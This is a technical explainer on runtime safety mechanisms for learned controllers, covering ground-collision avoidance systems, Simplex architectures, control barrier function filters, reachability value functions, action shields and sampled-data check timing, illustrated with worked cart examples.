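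The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. The counts of saves don't include any crashes the system failed to prevent.

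Hook and colleagues tested the NASA system in a simulated Cessna 172, starting from more than 60,000 random flight conditions. It protected the aircraft in 98.45% of cases. Many of the failures happened close to stall speed in steep mountains. The system did worse when it chose a left climbing turn (96.61%) than a right one (98.78%). The path prediction was less accurate for left turns, which may explain the difference.

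### The aviation standard and the regulators

Aviation authorities normally want evidence, gathered during design, that each piece of flight software works as intended. Developers often can't produce that evidence for a neural network. The international standards organisation ASTM offers a Simplex-style design as an alternative in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it wrote mainly for drones.

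The standard requires strong evidence for the components around the learned controller: an input checker, a monitor, a switch and one or more backups. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these need the same level of assurance that the learned controller would otherwise have needed. Developers can then use a learned controller that lacks such evidence and update it later with less recertification.

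F3269 sets two boundaries. Crossing the outer one counts as a failure. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the backup takes over, and the space between them is there for the recovery. Designers must account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must also work out the system's *coverage*:

coverage = (states where some backup works) ∩ (states where some monitor works)

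The aircraft may use the system only inside this set. A problem is covered only if a monitor can detect it and a backup can fix it.

Following the standard does not mean a regulator has approved the system. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) helped write the standard, and the agency sponsored Hook and colleagues' evaluation. But that evaluation, published in March 2025, carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. ASTM lists the 2021 edition of the standard as active.

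### Too early or too late

The main objection to switching is that doing it early wastes the learned controller's performance, while doing it late is unsafe. This conflict arises because, in practice, both the model and the recoverable region are imperfect. If both were exact, the module could wait until the last check at which the backup still works, and it would block only unrecoverable actions.

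The region that engineers can prove safe is usually smaller than the true safe region, because reachability tools overestimate the set of states the system could reach. The module therefore switches to the backup too early. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by extending the proven region during operation. When the learned controller proposes an action that leads outside the region, the software tries to prove that the backup would be safe from there as well. If it succeeds, it adds the new states to the region, and the learned controller keeps control.

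They tested this on a simulated racing car whose backup steers to the middle of the track and stops. The car needed many new proofs on its first lap, but only about 40 per lap later. The ordinary switching check took about 10 milliseconds, and a new proof took less than a second. When that is too long for the moving car, the backup can take over while the proof runs, and the result is ready for the next lap.

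Choosing how much to prove at once also involves a trade-off. In tests of 15,000 control cycles, the smallest extensions required 2,945 successful proofs, and the backup controller stepped in 123 times. Extensions four times as wide required 803 successful proofs, but more proof attempts failed, and the backup stepped in 268 times.

Extra proofs don't help if the model is wrong. If the cart's track is sometimes wet, the engineer has to plan for weaker braking, so the backup takes over earlier than necessary whenever the track is dry.

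Hook and colleagues ran the NASA ground-avoidance system on position data from 8,241 real Cessna 172 flight segments, about 3,377 hours in all. The system would have taken control unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of the segments, mostly around airports. The true figure may be somewhat lower, since they judged several activations on a training flight to be justified and traced others to faulty altitude data. An unnecessary climb just before landing could itself be dangerous. Hook and colleagues also cite earlier research in which pilots learned to ignore warning systems with frequent false alarms, or turned them off.

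The NASA system suppresses activations inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In one month's data, turning the suppression off raised the share of flights with an activation from 34% to 60%. But with it on, the system can't protect an aircraft inside those rectangles.

The objection holds for a fixed model and backup, because moving the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Better predictions and better backups can reduce both. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers had been adjusting the F-16 system's path predictions, recoveries and altitude buffers since 2010 so that it would protect in more situations with fewer nuisance activations. In Mehmood and colleagues' test with four aircraft, the collision-avoidance networks alone forced detours that kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them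 fly much straighter and still kept them 1,600 feet apart.

Even a well-timed switch replaces the learned controller's whole action. In another of Maderbacher and colleagues' tests, a controller kept pumping water into two connected tanks at a constant rate. Once the tanks were nearly full, the backup had to keep closing the valve, so control switched rapidly back and forth. Reducing the inflow slightly could have held the level steady.

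## How can a single unsafe action be corrected?

A safety filter can replace an unsafe action proposed by the learned controller with the closest permitted action, and leave permitted actions unchanged.

### The closest permitted action

At every check, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² over the available actions u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u_p is the proposed action and u is the action the filter sends to the plant. In many mechanical systems the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as in dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Then dh/dt is also linear in u, and the problem is to minimise a squared distance under linear constraints, which is a *quadratic program*. Computers solve small quadratic programs quickly.

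For the cart, the barrier condition is u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s², α = 1 per second and d = 12 m, h is 2 m and the limit is 5 × (0.2 − 1) = −4 m/s². If the network outputs full throttle, the filter brakes at 4 m/s² instead. If it outputs braking at 4.5 m/s², the filter does not change the command. At d = 50 m, h is 40 m and the limit is +15 m/s², three times what the motor can deliver, so the filter changes nothing.

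A larger α makes the filter act later and more sharply. At 12 m, α = 5 would let the cart hold its speed.

When an action has several parts, a small correction can change the unsafe part and keep the rest. Suppose a robot sets its velocity directly, there is a wall 1 m to its east, and the network proposes 3 m/s east and 4 m/s north. With h as the distance to the wall and α = 1 per second, the eastward speed may not exceed 1 m/s. The closest permitted velocity is therefore 1 m/s east and 4 m/s north. A backup controller that stops the robot would have stopped the northward motion too.

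*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to cruise control and lane keeping. The cruise control should hold the driver's set speed but also keep a safe distance from the car in front. The quadratic program treats the distance as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft one, which it can violate with a penalty. The paper contrasts this approach with earlier filters that correct the action only at the edge of the safe set. Those filters change the action abruptly, so it may flicker between two values.

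One program can also enforce several barrier conditions. The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues includes a simulated two-legged robot that has to land each foot on a stepping stone. Two barrier functions keep the moving foot inside one circle and outside another, and every path between the two circles ends on the stone.

### When no permitted action exists

If h is simply the cart's distance from the wall, h = d, the filter has nothing to adjust, because dh/dt = −v doesn't contain the action. One fix is to constrain the second derivative, which does contain it. With typical settings this gives u ≤ d − 2v (in metres and seconds). At 12 m and 10 m/s the cart would have to brake at 8 m/s², but its brakes can deliver only 5. The quadratic program therefore has no solution, even though braking at 5 m/s² would still stop the cart in time.

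Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study such conflicts between safety and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear plants with linear safety limits, they derive tests that identify the region where the program always has a solution.

The h based on stopping distance avoids the problem. Anywhere in the safe set, αh/v is at least zero, so the limit is never below −a and full braking always satisfies it. Ames and colleagues give a general method for constructing such functions. The engineer chooses an emergency manoeuvre and defines h(x) as the smallest margin the plant would have while carrying out that manoeuvre from x. For the cart, using distance from the wall as the margin and full braking as the manoeuvre gives the h based on stopping distance. Under certain smoothness conditions, the manoeuvre itself always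 satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter always has at least one allowed action.

When no such formula exists, software has to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how h changes with each state variable, which takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. Engineers of industrial plants sometimes have a safe set but no barrier function for it. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) turns a convex safe set into a barrier function by measuring how far the set would have to shrink before its edge reached the current state. A single parameter sets how early the filter intervenes.

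### The best achievable worst margin

An h built from one manoeuvre can be too pessimistic. If a car can no longer stop before an obstacle but could still swerve around it, an h based on braking counts the car as lost. The *safety value function* considers every possible controller instead:

V(x) = the maximum, over all controllers, of the smallest margin ℓ along the resulting path

Here ℓ measures how far a state is from failure, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. V(x) is therefore the best worst margin that any controller can achieve from x. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the viability kernel, and from any other state no controller can avoid failure. For the cart, no manoeuvre beats full braking, so V is the same as h.

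Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* how to include disturbances by treating the problem as a game. The controller acts to maximize the margin, and the disturbance is assumed to take the values that minimize it. An aircraft controller that wins this game is safe in any wind within the assumed limits. If the cart's brakes can deliver between 4 and 5 m/s², the worst case is 4. At 12 m and 10 m/s, V then drops from 2 m to −0.5 m.

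To compute V, a program divides the states into a grid and repeats one update until the values settle:

V(x) ← min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over disturbances of V(next state) }

In a coarse version of the cart example without disturbances, the cart is d cells from the wall, and in each step it can change its speed v by at most one before moving v cells. Every value starts at V(d, v) = d. At d = 2, v = 3, the best action is to brake to v = 2, which leaves the cart touching the wall at d = 0, so the first update lowers V(2, 3) from 2 to 0. The same update lowers V(0, 2) to −1, because even after braking again the cart would move one cell too far. The second update uses this new value and lowers V(2, 3) to −1. Further updates leave it there, which means that the cart cannot avoid the crash even though it is still two cells from the wall.

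The filter passes an action if V will still be at least zero afterwards, whatever the disturbance, and otherwise substitutes the action that maximizes V. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, call this filter *least restrictive* because it blocks only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. A task controller used with it can still reach the best performance that safety allows. The filter must leave all other actions unchanged. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that a controller that always followed V would be much too cautious, because it would never let the margin shrink.

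A filter that acts only at the edge, where V reaches zero, makes the control abrupt again. With continuous checking, the least restrictive filter would let the cart accelerate fully at 12 m, then brake as hard as possible once V reached zero. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) compares three designs. One switches to the safest action at the edge, another picks the safe action closest to the proposed one at the edge, and the third applies a barrier condition to V everywhere. In a simulated blimp flight among spherical obstacles, the switching filter prevented collisions but made the controls jump between their limits.

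They compared the designs in more detail on a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing pad within one second. They recommend the barrier version, with a setting that lets the rocket approach the edge fairly quickly. It gave smooth control with a small penalty in fuel and distance, though it took longer to compute. Most of the filtered rockets still stopped just short of the pad, because each correction came one simulation step late.

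Hsu and colleagues point out that V is a valid barrier function wherever it is differentiable, so V can be combined with a barrier condition.

### The cost of computing V

The grid is the main obstacle because its number of points, like the number of boxes in offline verification, multiplies with every added state variable. With 101 points per variable, six variables need more than 10¹² points, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). Borquez and colleagues used about 5.6 million points for the blimp, which has four state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

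Larger problems need approximations. Borquez and colleagues trained a neural network to represent V for the rocket, which has six state variables. Training took about two hours on one graphics card. They then computed a high-confidence bound on the network's error. *CrossSafe* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning version for systems with many variables. A learned V can be useful, but it guarantees nothing without a further check. One remedy is to train only the fallback controller and simulate its plan before relying on it, much as Black-Box Simplex does.

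Hsu and colleagues prove that the Simplex guarantee extends to barrier filters and value functions under two conditions. The check may pass an action only if a fallback controller could keep the plant safe afterwards, and the filter must choose a passing action whenever the fallback's own action would pass. The fallback may never have to act, since the cart's filter, for example, might only brake gently as long as full braking would still work. For barrier filters, the proof leaves out errors that build up between checks.

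The theorem also covers a robot exploring an unmapped building where nothing else moves. Its filter allows a move only if the robot could then stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free.

### Tables of permitted actions

Finding the closest safe action works well when actions vary continuously. Discrete actions, such as opening a valve that can only be open or closed, or a language model's next tool call, can't be adjusted slightly to make them safer. For these, engineers can compute a *shield*, which lists the permitted actions in each state.

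The coarse cart shows how. Start with all states in which the cart has not crashed. Remove every state from which all actions lead to a crash, then every state from which all actions lead to a crash or a removed state, and continue until nothing changes. An action is permitted if it leads to one of the remaining states. With a top speed of 4, the result for the lower speeds is:

| Speed | Doomed | Brake only | Brake or hold | Any action |
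|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | d = 0 | d = 1 to 2 | d ≥ 3 |
| 2 | d = 0 | d = 1 to 2 | d = 3 to 5 | d ≥ 6 |
| 3 | d = 0 to 2 | d = 3 to 5 | d = 6 to 9 | d ≥ 10 |

All the hard work happens in advance. While the cart runs, the shield only looks up a row.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues extended this method to controllers that learn. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second, and the inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The learner has to discover how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

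The designers write the safety rules in a formal logic and add a rough model of the tank. Software combines the two into a game with 602 states, in which the controller chooses the valve setting and the environment chooses the flows. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still keep to the safety rules afterwards, whatever flows the environment chooses. It forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. When the level is low, it keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it would stop the inflow for three seconds, and the tank could lose 3 litres in that time.

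Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. Like the other guarantees, this one depends on the model being right.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Replacement also works for a controller that has finished training. During training, the designer can penalise the learner for proposing a forbidden action or give it the reward from the replacement action. Neither method ensures that the learner stops proposing forbidden actions, so the shield must stay on after training.

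The early experiments used simulated tasks and games. Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields in several reinforcement learning scenarios. Giacobbe and colleagues later wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and built shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead. Könighofer and colleagues, who describe this work, judged in 2022 that the resulting players were the safest available for those games. They add that shielding during training can improve performance when following the safety rules also helps with the task.

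For large environments, the table takes too long to compute and too much space to store. It helps to leave out of the model everything that doesn't affect safety. A shield can also analyse the next few decisions while the system runs, but the analysis isn't guaranteed to finish in time.

### Permitting a small risk

Requiring an absolute guarantee of safety can rule out too many actions. If the tank's valve has a one-in-a-million chance of sticking open permanently, every opening could cause an overflow. A shield that allows no risk would have to keep the valve closed, and the tank would run dry.

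*Probabilistic shields* use a *Markov decision process*, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For each action, software computes the probability that the system will stay safe if all its later actions are as safe as possible. The shield blocks any action whose probability is too low, either in absolute terms or compared with the safest action available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced this approach for learning agents, and *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it.

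Total risk can keep growing even when a shield limits the risk of each action. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut with a 1% chance of a crash or a detour with none, and the shield permits any action that leaves at least a 99% chance of staying safe. The robot may then take the shortcut every time. After 50 shortcuts, the chance that it has crashed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that in some systems no shield, whatever its threshold, can both guarantee a limit on the probability of harm and leave alone every controller that meets the limit. Suppose a fair coin sends a system left or right, and on each side the controller can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm. The total probability of harm may be at most 50%. A controller that chooses the harmful action on only one side meets this limit,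 but one that chooses it on both sides always causes harm. When the coin has sent the system left, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on the right. If it allows the harmful action on both sides, it lets through the controller that always causes harm. If it blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a controller that meets the limit.

A shield can still keep the total risk within the limit if it allows risk only in places fixed in advance, such as on the left. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step, from recorded runs or during operation. The shields are safe throughout and permit more as they grow, though a permissive one may need very many records. Two simpler designs did worse in their experiments. Shields based on worst-case assumptions about unobserved branches permitted the same actions as absolute shields, while those based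 on best-case assumptions blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

### A monitor with machine-checked code

A programming error in a filter can undo its guarantee. In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) therefore used Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, to write a monitor for robots that work beside people. The proofs apply directly to the code that runs, so nobody has to show separately that the program matches a verified design.

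The monitor reads the distance to the nearest person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. It compares them with fixed thresholds, assigns one of four risk levels and selects a response for the robot's controller. (It therefore does more than raise an alarm, although Rashid calls it a monitor.)

| Risk level | Typical cause | Permitted responses | Selected response |
|---|---|---|---|
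| Safe | all readings normal | all four | continue |
| Warning | person fairly close, or robot too fast | slow down or either kind of stop | slow down |
| Danger | person very close, or force too high | protective or emergency stop | protective stop |
| Emergency | emergency signal | emergency stop | emergency stop |

Lean checked three main theorems: the selected response is always one the table permits, no permitted response is milder, and the robot continues at normal speed only if the risk level is "safe". Rashid ran the monitor on seven made-up situations, from an empty workspace to an emergency, and it selected the expected response each time.

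The three theorems hold for any choice of thresholds, so they don't rule out a collision. If an arm needs 30 cm to stop and the engineer sets the stopping threshold at 10 cm, the arm can still hit someone. The proofs don't model how the robot or the person moves, and they take the sensor readings as given. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot.

Könighofer and colleagues describe *Justified Speculative Control*, a method by Fulton and Platzer, which starts from a safety proof that includes a model of the environment. While the environment behaves as the model predicts, a provably correct monitor restricts the learner to actions the proof covers. When the environment deviates from the model, the learner may choose other actions, including unsafe ones. Training can then reward the learner for returning to states the model describes, which makes harm less likely, but safety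 is no longer guaranteed.

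## How often must checks at fixed times run?

The safety proof for a barrier filter assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously, but a computer corrects it only once per sampling interval T. A longer interval requires a larger margin between the system and the edge of the safe set, so the largest margin an engineer can accept determines how often the checks must run.

### What goes wrong between checks

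The barrier condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh, can hold at a check and fail a moment later, because both sides change while the action stays the same. This is why the cart that passed a check 12 m from the wall, at 10 m/s and with α = 10 per second, could no longer stop before the wall 0.1 seconds later. At the check, full throttle gave dh/dt = −20 m/s, exactly the limit −αh. After 0.05 seconds, dh/dt was −20.5 m/s, well below the limit, which had risen to −9.9 m/s because h had shrunk from 2 m to 0.99 m.

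The filter can also be inactive at the moment of the check. For the cart, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), so at a standstill dh/dt is zero whatever the action, and the filter would allow full throttle 1 cm from the wall. With continuous checking this does no harm, because the filter starts to brake as soon as the cart moves. With T = 0.1 s, the throttle would move the cart 2.5 cm in one interval if nothing were in the way, so it would hit the wall before the next check. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* (2024) warns that even a momentary lapse can let through an action that the next step can't correct. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) combines several barrier functions, which keep the filter active, with an upper limit on T.

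### Room for the worst controller

Suppose nobody trusts the controller, and it may accelerate fully until the next check. By the Simplex switching test, the cart then needs h ≥ 2vT + aT². At 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², this means

d ≥ 10 + 20T + 5T² metres.

| Sampling interval | Required distance | Extra distance due to sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 10.20 m | 0.20 m |
| 0.05 s | 11.01 m | 1.01 m |
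| 0.1 s | 12.05 m | 2.05 m |
| 0.2 s | 14.20 m | 4.20 m |
| 0.5 s | 21.25 m | 11.25 m |
| 1 s | 35.00 m | 25.00 m |

Half of the 20T is the distance the cart would cover before the next check at constant speed. The other half is the extra stopping distance it would need because it is going faster by then. The formula also covers a controller that changes its action many times between checks, since no sequence of actions reduces h faster than constant full throttle.

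Solving for T gives the longest safe interval between checks, √(4 + m/5) − 2 seconds, where m is the distance in metres the engineer can spare beyond the 10 m stopping distance. With 1 m to spare, the checks must run about 20 times a second, and with 10 cm about 200 times a second.

### Tightening the barrier condition

For most plants nobody can write down the worst case so easily. In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou instead add a margin to the barrier condition. (They count states with h ≤ 0 as safe, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs.)

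Their first margin keeps the barrier condition true at every instant. Call dh/dt + αh the *slack*, which must never become negative. Two limits bound how much slack the system can lose in one interval:

- Δ is the greatest speed of the state, meaning the largest possible length of the vector dx/dt. In one interval the state moves at most ΔT.
- L is a Lipschitz constant, the most the slack can change per unit of movement when the action stays fixed. It adds up three parts: one for the part of dh/dt that doesn't depend on the action, one for the part that does, and one for αh.

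The slack can therefore fall by at most LΔT before the next check. If the filter starts with at least that much, some slack always remains:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + LΔT.

The second margin uses the fact that safety only requires h to stay non-negative. The barrier condition itself may fail for a moment. Let η be the fastest rate at which dh/dt can fall while the action is held. The new condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ½Tη, with αT ≤ 1.

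To see that this is enough, let τ be the time since the check. Since dh/dt falls by at most ητ, h has lost at most ½ητ² more than a steady rate would predict:

h(τ) ≥ h(0) + τ·dh/dt(0) − ½ητ² ≥ (1 − ατ)h(0) + ½ητ(T − τ).

Neither term on the right can be negative during the interval, so h stays at or above zero.

This margin is at most half the first one. The rate at which dh/dt changes is at most its Lipschitz constant times the speed of the state, so η is at most LΔ, and ½Tη is at most ½LΔT. The half appears because the loss in dh/dt starts at zero and grows to at most ηT, so it averages at most ½ηT, while the first method reserves the full final amount. The first method also needs room for changes in αh, which the second leaves out.

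For the cart, dh/dt falls fastest under full throttle, at 2a = 10 m/s². With T = 0.1 s, the second-order margin is 0.5 m/s. At 12 m, this margin raises the lower limit on dh/dt from −20 to −19.5 m/s, and the filter reduces the throttle from 5 to 4.75 m/s². The cart reaches the next check with h = 4 mm and can still stop. The first-order margin, with the same α and distances in metres, is about 29 m/s.

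With α = 1/T, the second-order condition allows full throttle at 10 m/s at distances of 12.05 m or more, the same threshold as in the worst-case calculation. It is slightly cautious about milder actions, for example requiring 11.05 m to hold the speed when 11 m would be enough.

Some problems have a limit on T that needs no Lipschitz constants. In *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026), the limit depends only on two tuning rates that play the role of α. The limit is 0.62 s if both rates are 1 per second and 0.062 s if both are 10 per second. The proof assumes that the obstacle doesn't accelerate during the interval.

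### How much of the safe set is lost

Near the edge of the safe set, the added margin is larger than αh, so the filter requires h to increase. As a result, the system may be unable to enter a strip just inside the edge. For the second-order condition, this strip can be as narrow as ½T²η, which is 5 cm for the cart at T = 0.1 s. The first-order strip shrinks only in proportion to T, because raising α also raises L.

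Breeden and colleagues calculated the narrowest possible strips for two simulated systems. One is a unicycle, a simple vehicle controlled by its speed and turning rate, which has to drive around an obstacle. The other is a spacecraft that has to turn an instrument to a new direction while keeping it at least 36 degrees away from an object such as the sun. The widths are in units of h.

| Sampling interval | Unicycle, first-order | Unicycle, second-order | Spacecraft, first-order | Spacecraft, second-order |
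|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.013 | 2.0 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.054 | 0.00013 | 0.20 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 | 0.020 | 0.0000013 |

In simulations at T = 0.1, the unicycle turned away from its target under the first-order margin but drove around the obstacle under the second-order margin. When a second obstacle left a corridor only 0.3 units wide, the unicycle got through only with the second-order margin. The first-order margin for the unicycle was 570 and the second-order margin was 0.13, while an older formula, which lets the possible movement of the state grow exponentially with T, gave a margin of about 10⁵⁰.

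The spacecraft drifted away from its target direction when the first-order margin used constants that hold over the whole safe set. The table suggests that it drifted because a strip 2.0 wide covers every direction in which it could settle. A spacecraft at rest can't have h above 1.81 in any direction. The first-order margin did work for the spacecraft when the constants were computed only for the states reachable in the next interval. Such local margins are smaller, but the computer has to recalculate them at every check.

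### When no action passes

These guarantees hold only while the filter can find an action that meets the tightened condition. Breeden and colleagues prove that, for short enough T, such an action always exists if at every safe state some action satisfies the ordinary barrier condition by a fixed margin. The cart has no such margin, because at the edge of the safe set full braking only keeps h constant. Once h is below 5 cm, full braking fails the tightened condition at T = 0.1 s, although it is safe. The designer therefore has to program the filter to brake fully whenever it finds no action that meets the condition.

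The same problem remains in recent work. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) used the second-order margin for a simulated turning vehicle and a flying robot. Their filter found a safe action throughout every trajectory they evaluated, but they have no proof that it always will. They could build a reserve into the barrier function, but this would shrink the region they can certify.

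In *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025) extended the second-order margin to cases where the action affects only a higher derivative of h, as when h is a plain distance. They simulated a robot that had to get past a round obstacle and reach a target within five seconds, with T = 0.1 s. When the robot started facing the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side, the ordinary filter let it cross the obstacle's edge. The tightened filter kept it safe until the optimisation had no solution. A third version succeeded from every starting direction they tried. It can lower the margin it requires at the end of an interval, but never below zero, so the safety proof still holds.

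### Delays and disturbances

The margins so far are for a system in which actions take effect immediately and the filter knows the exact state. If the cart's brakes respond 0.1 s late, an untrusted controller can act for 0.2 s after a check before braking starts, and the required distance rises from 12.05 m to 14.20 m.

Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, avoid much of this extra distance when the delay is known and lasts a whole number of sampling intervals. The computer stores the actions it has sent that have not yet taken effect. It simulates them to predict the state when the new action will arrive, and applies the filter to that predicted state. If the cart's stored command is to hold its speed, the delay adds only the 1 m the cart travels before the new action arrives, and 13.05 m is enough. The proof assumes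 an accurate model and a starting state from which the system stays safe until the first action arrives.

A stricter filter can cover the time between checks by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every state the system could reach in one interval under any available action. This is cautious, because the filter has to allow for actions it won't choose. In a simulated test, a Segway had to stay within half a metre of its starting point. The ordinary filter managed this at 40 checks per second, but failed at 20 and with a delay of 30 milliseconds. The stricter filter kept the Segway safe.

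Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2023), in *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, add bounded disturbances and measurement errors. Their simulated robot had to stay 5 m from the centre of an obstacle, with position measurements up to 0.5 m off in each direction and T = 0.1 s. The ordinary filter caused a collision, while theirs avoided one in all 100 random runs. With their filter, the robot's closest approach was typically about 7.7 m, compared with 5.1 m for the ordinary filter when there were no disturbances or errors.

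Little of that extra distance was due to sampling. At the starting position, the computed margin was 34.8 for T = 0.1 s and 32.0 for T = 0.01 s, so checking ten times as often would have reduced it by only 8%. The guarantee is also not fully proved, because the software calculates where the robot could be only at the end of each interval, and Oruganti and colleagues checked only numerically that the end is the worst moment. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) extends bounds on the change between samples to groups of agents that include adversaries.

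### Accepting a slightly larger safe set

An engineer can also keep the ordinary filter and calculate how far the system might leave the safe set. For the cart with αT ≤ 1, h can't fall below −aT² as long as the cart brakes fully whenever the filter finds no solution. The distance aT² is 5 cm at T = 0.1 s and 1.25 m at T = 0.5 s. At T = 0.1 s, if the engineer enters a wall position 5 cm in front of the real wall, the cart never touches the real wall.

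*Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) calls a related property *practical safety*: any violation can be made as small as desired by sampling fast enough. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames give a sufficient condition. The system stays in the larger set h ≥ −ε if

T ≤ αε/(KλB),

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the whole controller, λ limits how strongly the action affects dh/dt, and B is the greatest speed of the state. If the controller's output changes abruptly with the state, K is large and T must be very short. They say that such constants are hard to find in practice and that the resulting intervals are too cautious, which is one reason they also study checks timed by the state.

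A filter can keep the original safe set by adding an extra push to every action in the direction that increases h. In simulated cruise control that started at the edge of the safe set, the car left the set under the unmodified filter at every sampling frequency shown, and the extra push prevented this. The method needs actuators with spare force, and the cart has none at the edge, where it is already braking fully.

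The opposite approach is to shrink the safe set in advance. *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) treats this as the standard remedy. The padding is about the steepest slope of h, multiplied by the state's greatest speed and by T. For the cart at 10 m/s and T = 0.1 s, the padding is 2.7 m, far more than the 5 cm it needs. *Power System CBFs* (2026) instead calculates how much to enlarge the safe set when a command stays fixed between samples.

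### Comparing one sample with the next

Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, do without derivatives. Their filter predicts h at the next sample and requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now) + δ, with γ between 0 and 1.

The buffer δ guards against h dipping below zero and recovering between samples. It is large enough if it equals the steepest slope of h times the greatest speed of the state times T, the same product as the padding. The filter needs an accurate prediction, and every state must have an action that satisfies the condition. Its main advantage is that it can handle limits that depend on the action itself, such as a vehicle's risk of rolling over, which rises with both its speed and its turning rate.

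The methods differ a good deal for the cart. The table uses v = 10 m/s, T = 0.1 s, α = 10 per second and γ = 1. The constants cover the states the cart could reach within the interval.

| Method | Allows full throttle from | Rejects even full braking within |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 12.05 m | 10.00 m |
| Second-order margin | 12.05 m | 10.05 m |
| Zero-order condition with full buffer | 14.76 m | 12.71 m |
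| First-order margin | 14.94 m | 12.94 m |

The cart doesn't need the zero-order buffer. While it rolls towards the wall, no action can make h increase, so h can't dip and recover between samples. Without the buffer, the zero-order condition matches the exact calculation.

Tan and colleagues also used a smaller buffer than their theorem requires. In one simulation, a point mass approached a position limit at an initial speed of 2, with T = 0.1 s. Their formula gives a buffer of at least 0.2, but they used 0.01. The mass stayed within the limit, although the theorem didn't guarantee that it would. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* (2025) extends the method to moving obstacles and uncertain dynamics.

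## Can checks run only when they are needed?

A fixed-rate timer has to be fast enough for the most dangerous moment, so it runs more checks than necessary the rest of the time. The cart at 10 m/s needs about 20 checks a second when it has 1 m to spare, but 50 m from the wall it could go more than a second without one. Extra checks use battery power, computing time and network capacity, and frequent changes of action wear out actuators. Engineers have therefore looked for ways to schedule the controller's updates based on the state of the plant. In an *update*, the controller reads the state and computes a new action.

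### Three ways to time an update

In *event-triggered control*, a sensor continuously measures the plant's state, and the controller updates its action when the state meets a condition called the *trigger rule*. Between updates, the plant keeps receiving the old action.

In *self-triggered control*, the computer calculates at each update when the next one has to happen, so it doesn't need to monitor the plant until then.

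*Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the computer tests a trigger rule at fixed times to decide whether to update.

| Scheme | Reads the state | Updates the action | Shortest time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timer | every T seconds | every T seconds | T |
| Event-triggered | continuously | when the trigger rule fires | needs a proof |
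| Periodic event-triggered | every T seconds | at a reading where the rule fires | T |
| Self-triggered | only at updates | at the time computed in advance | needs a proof |

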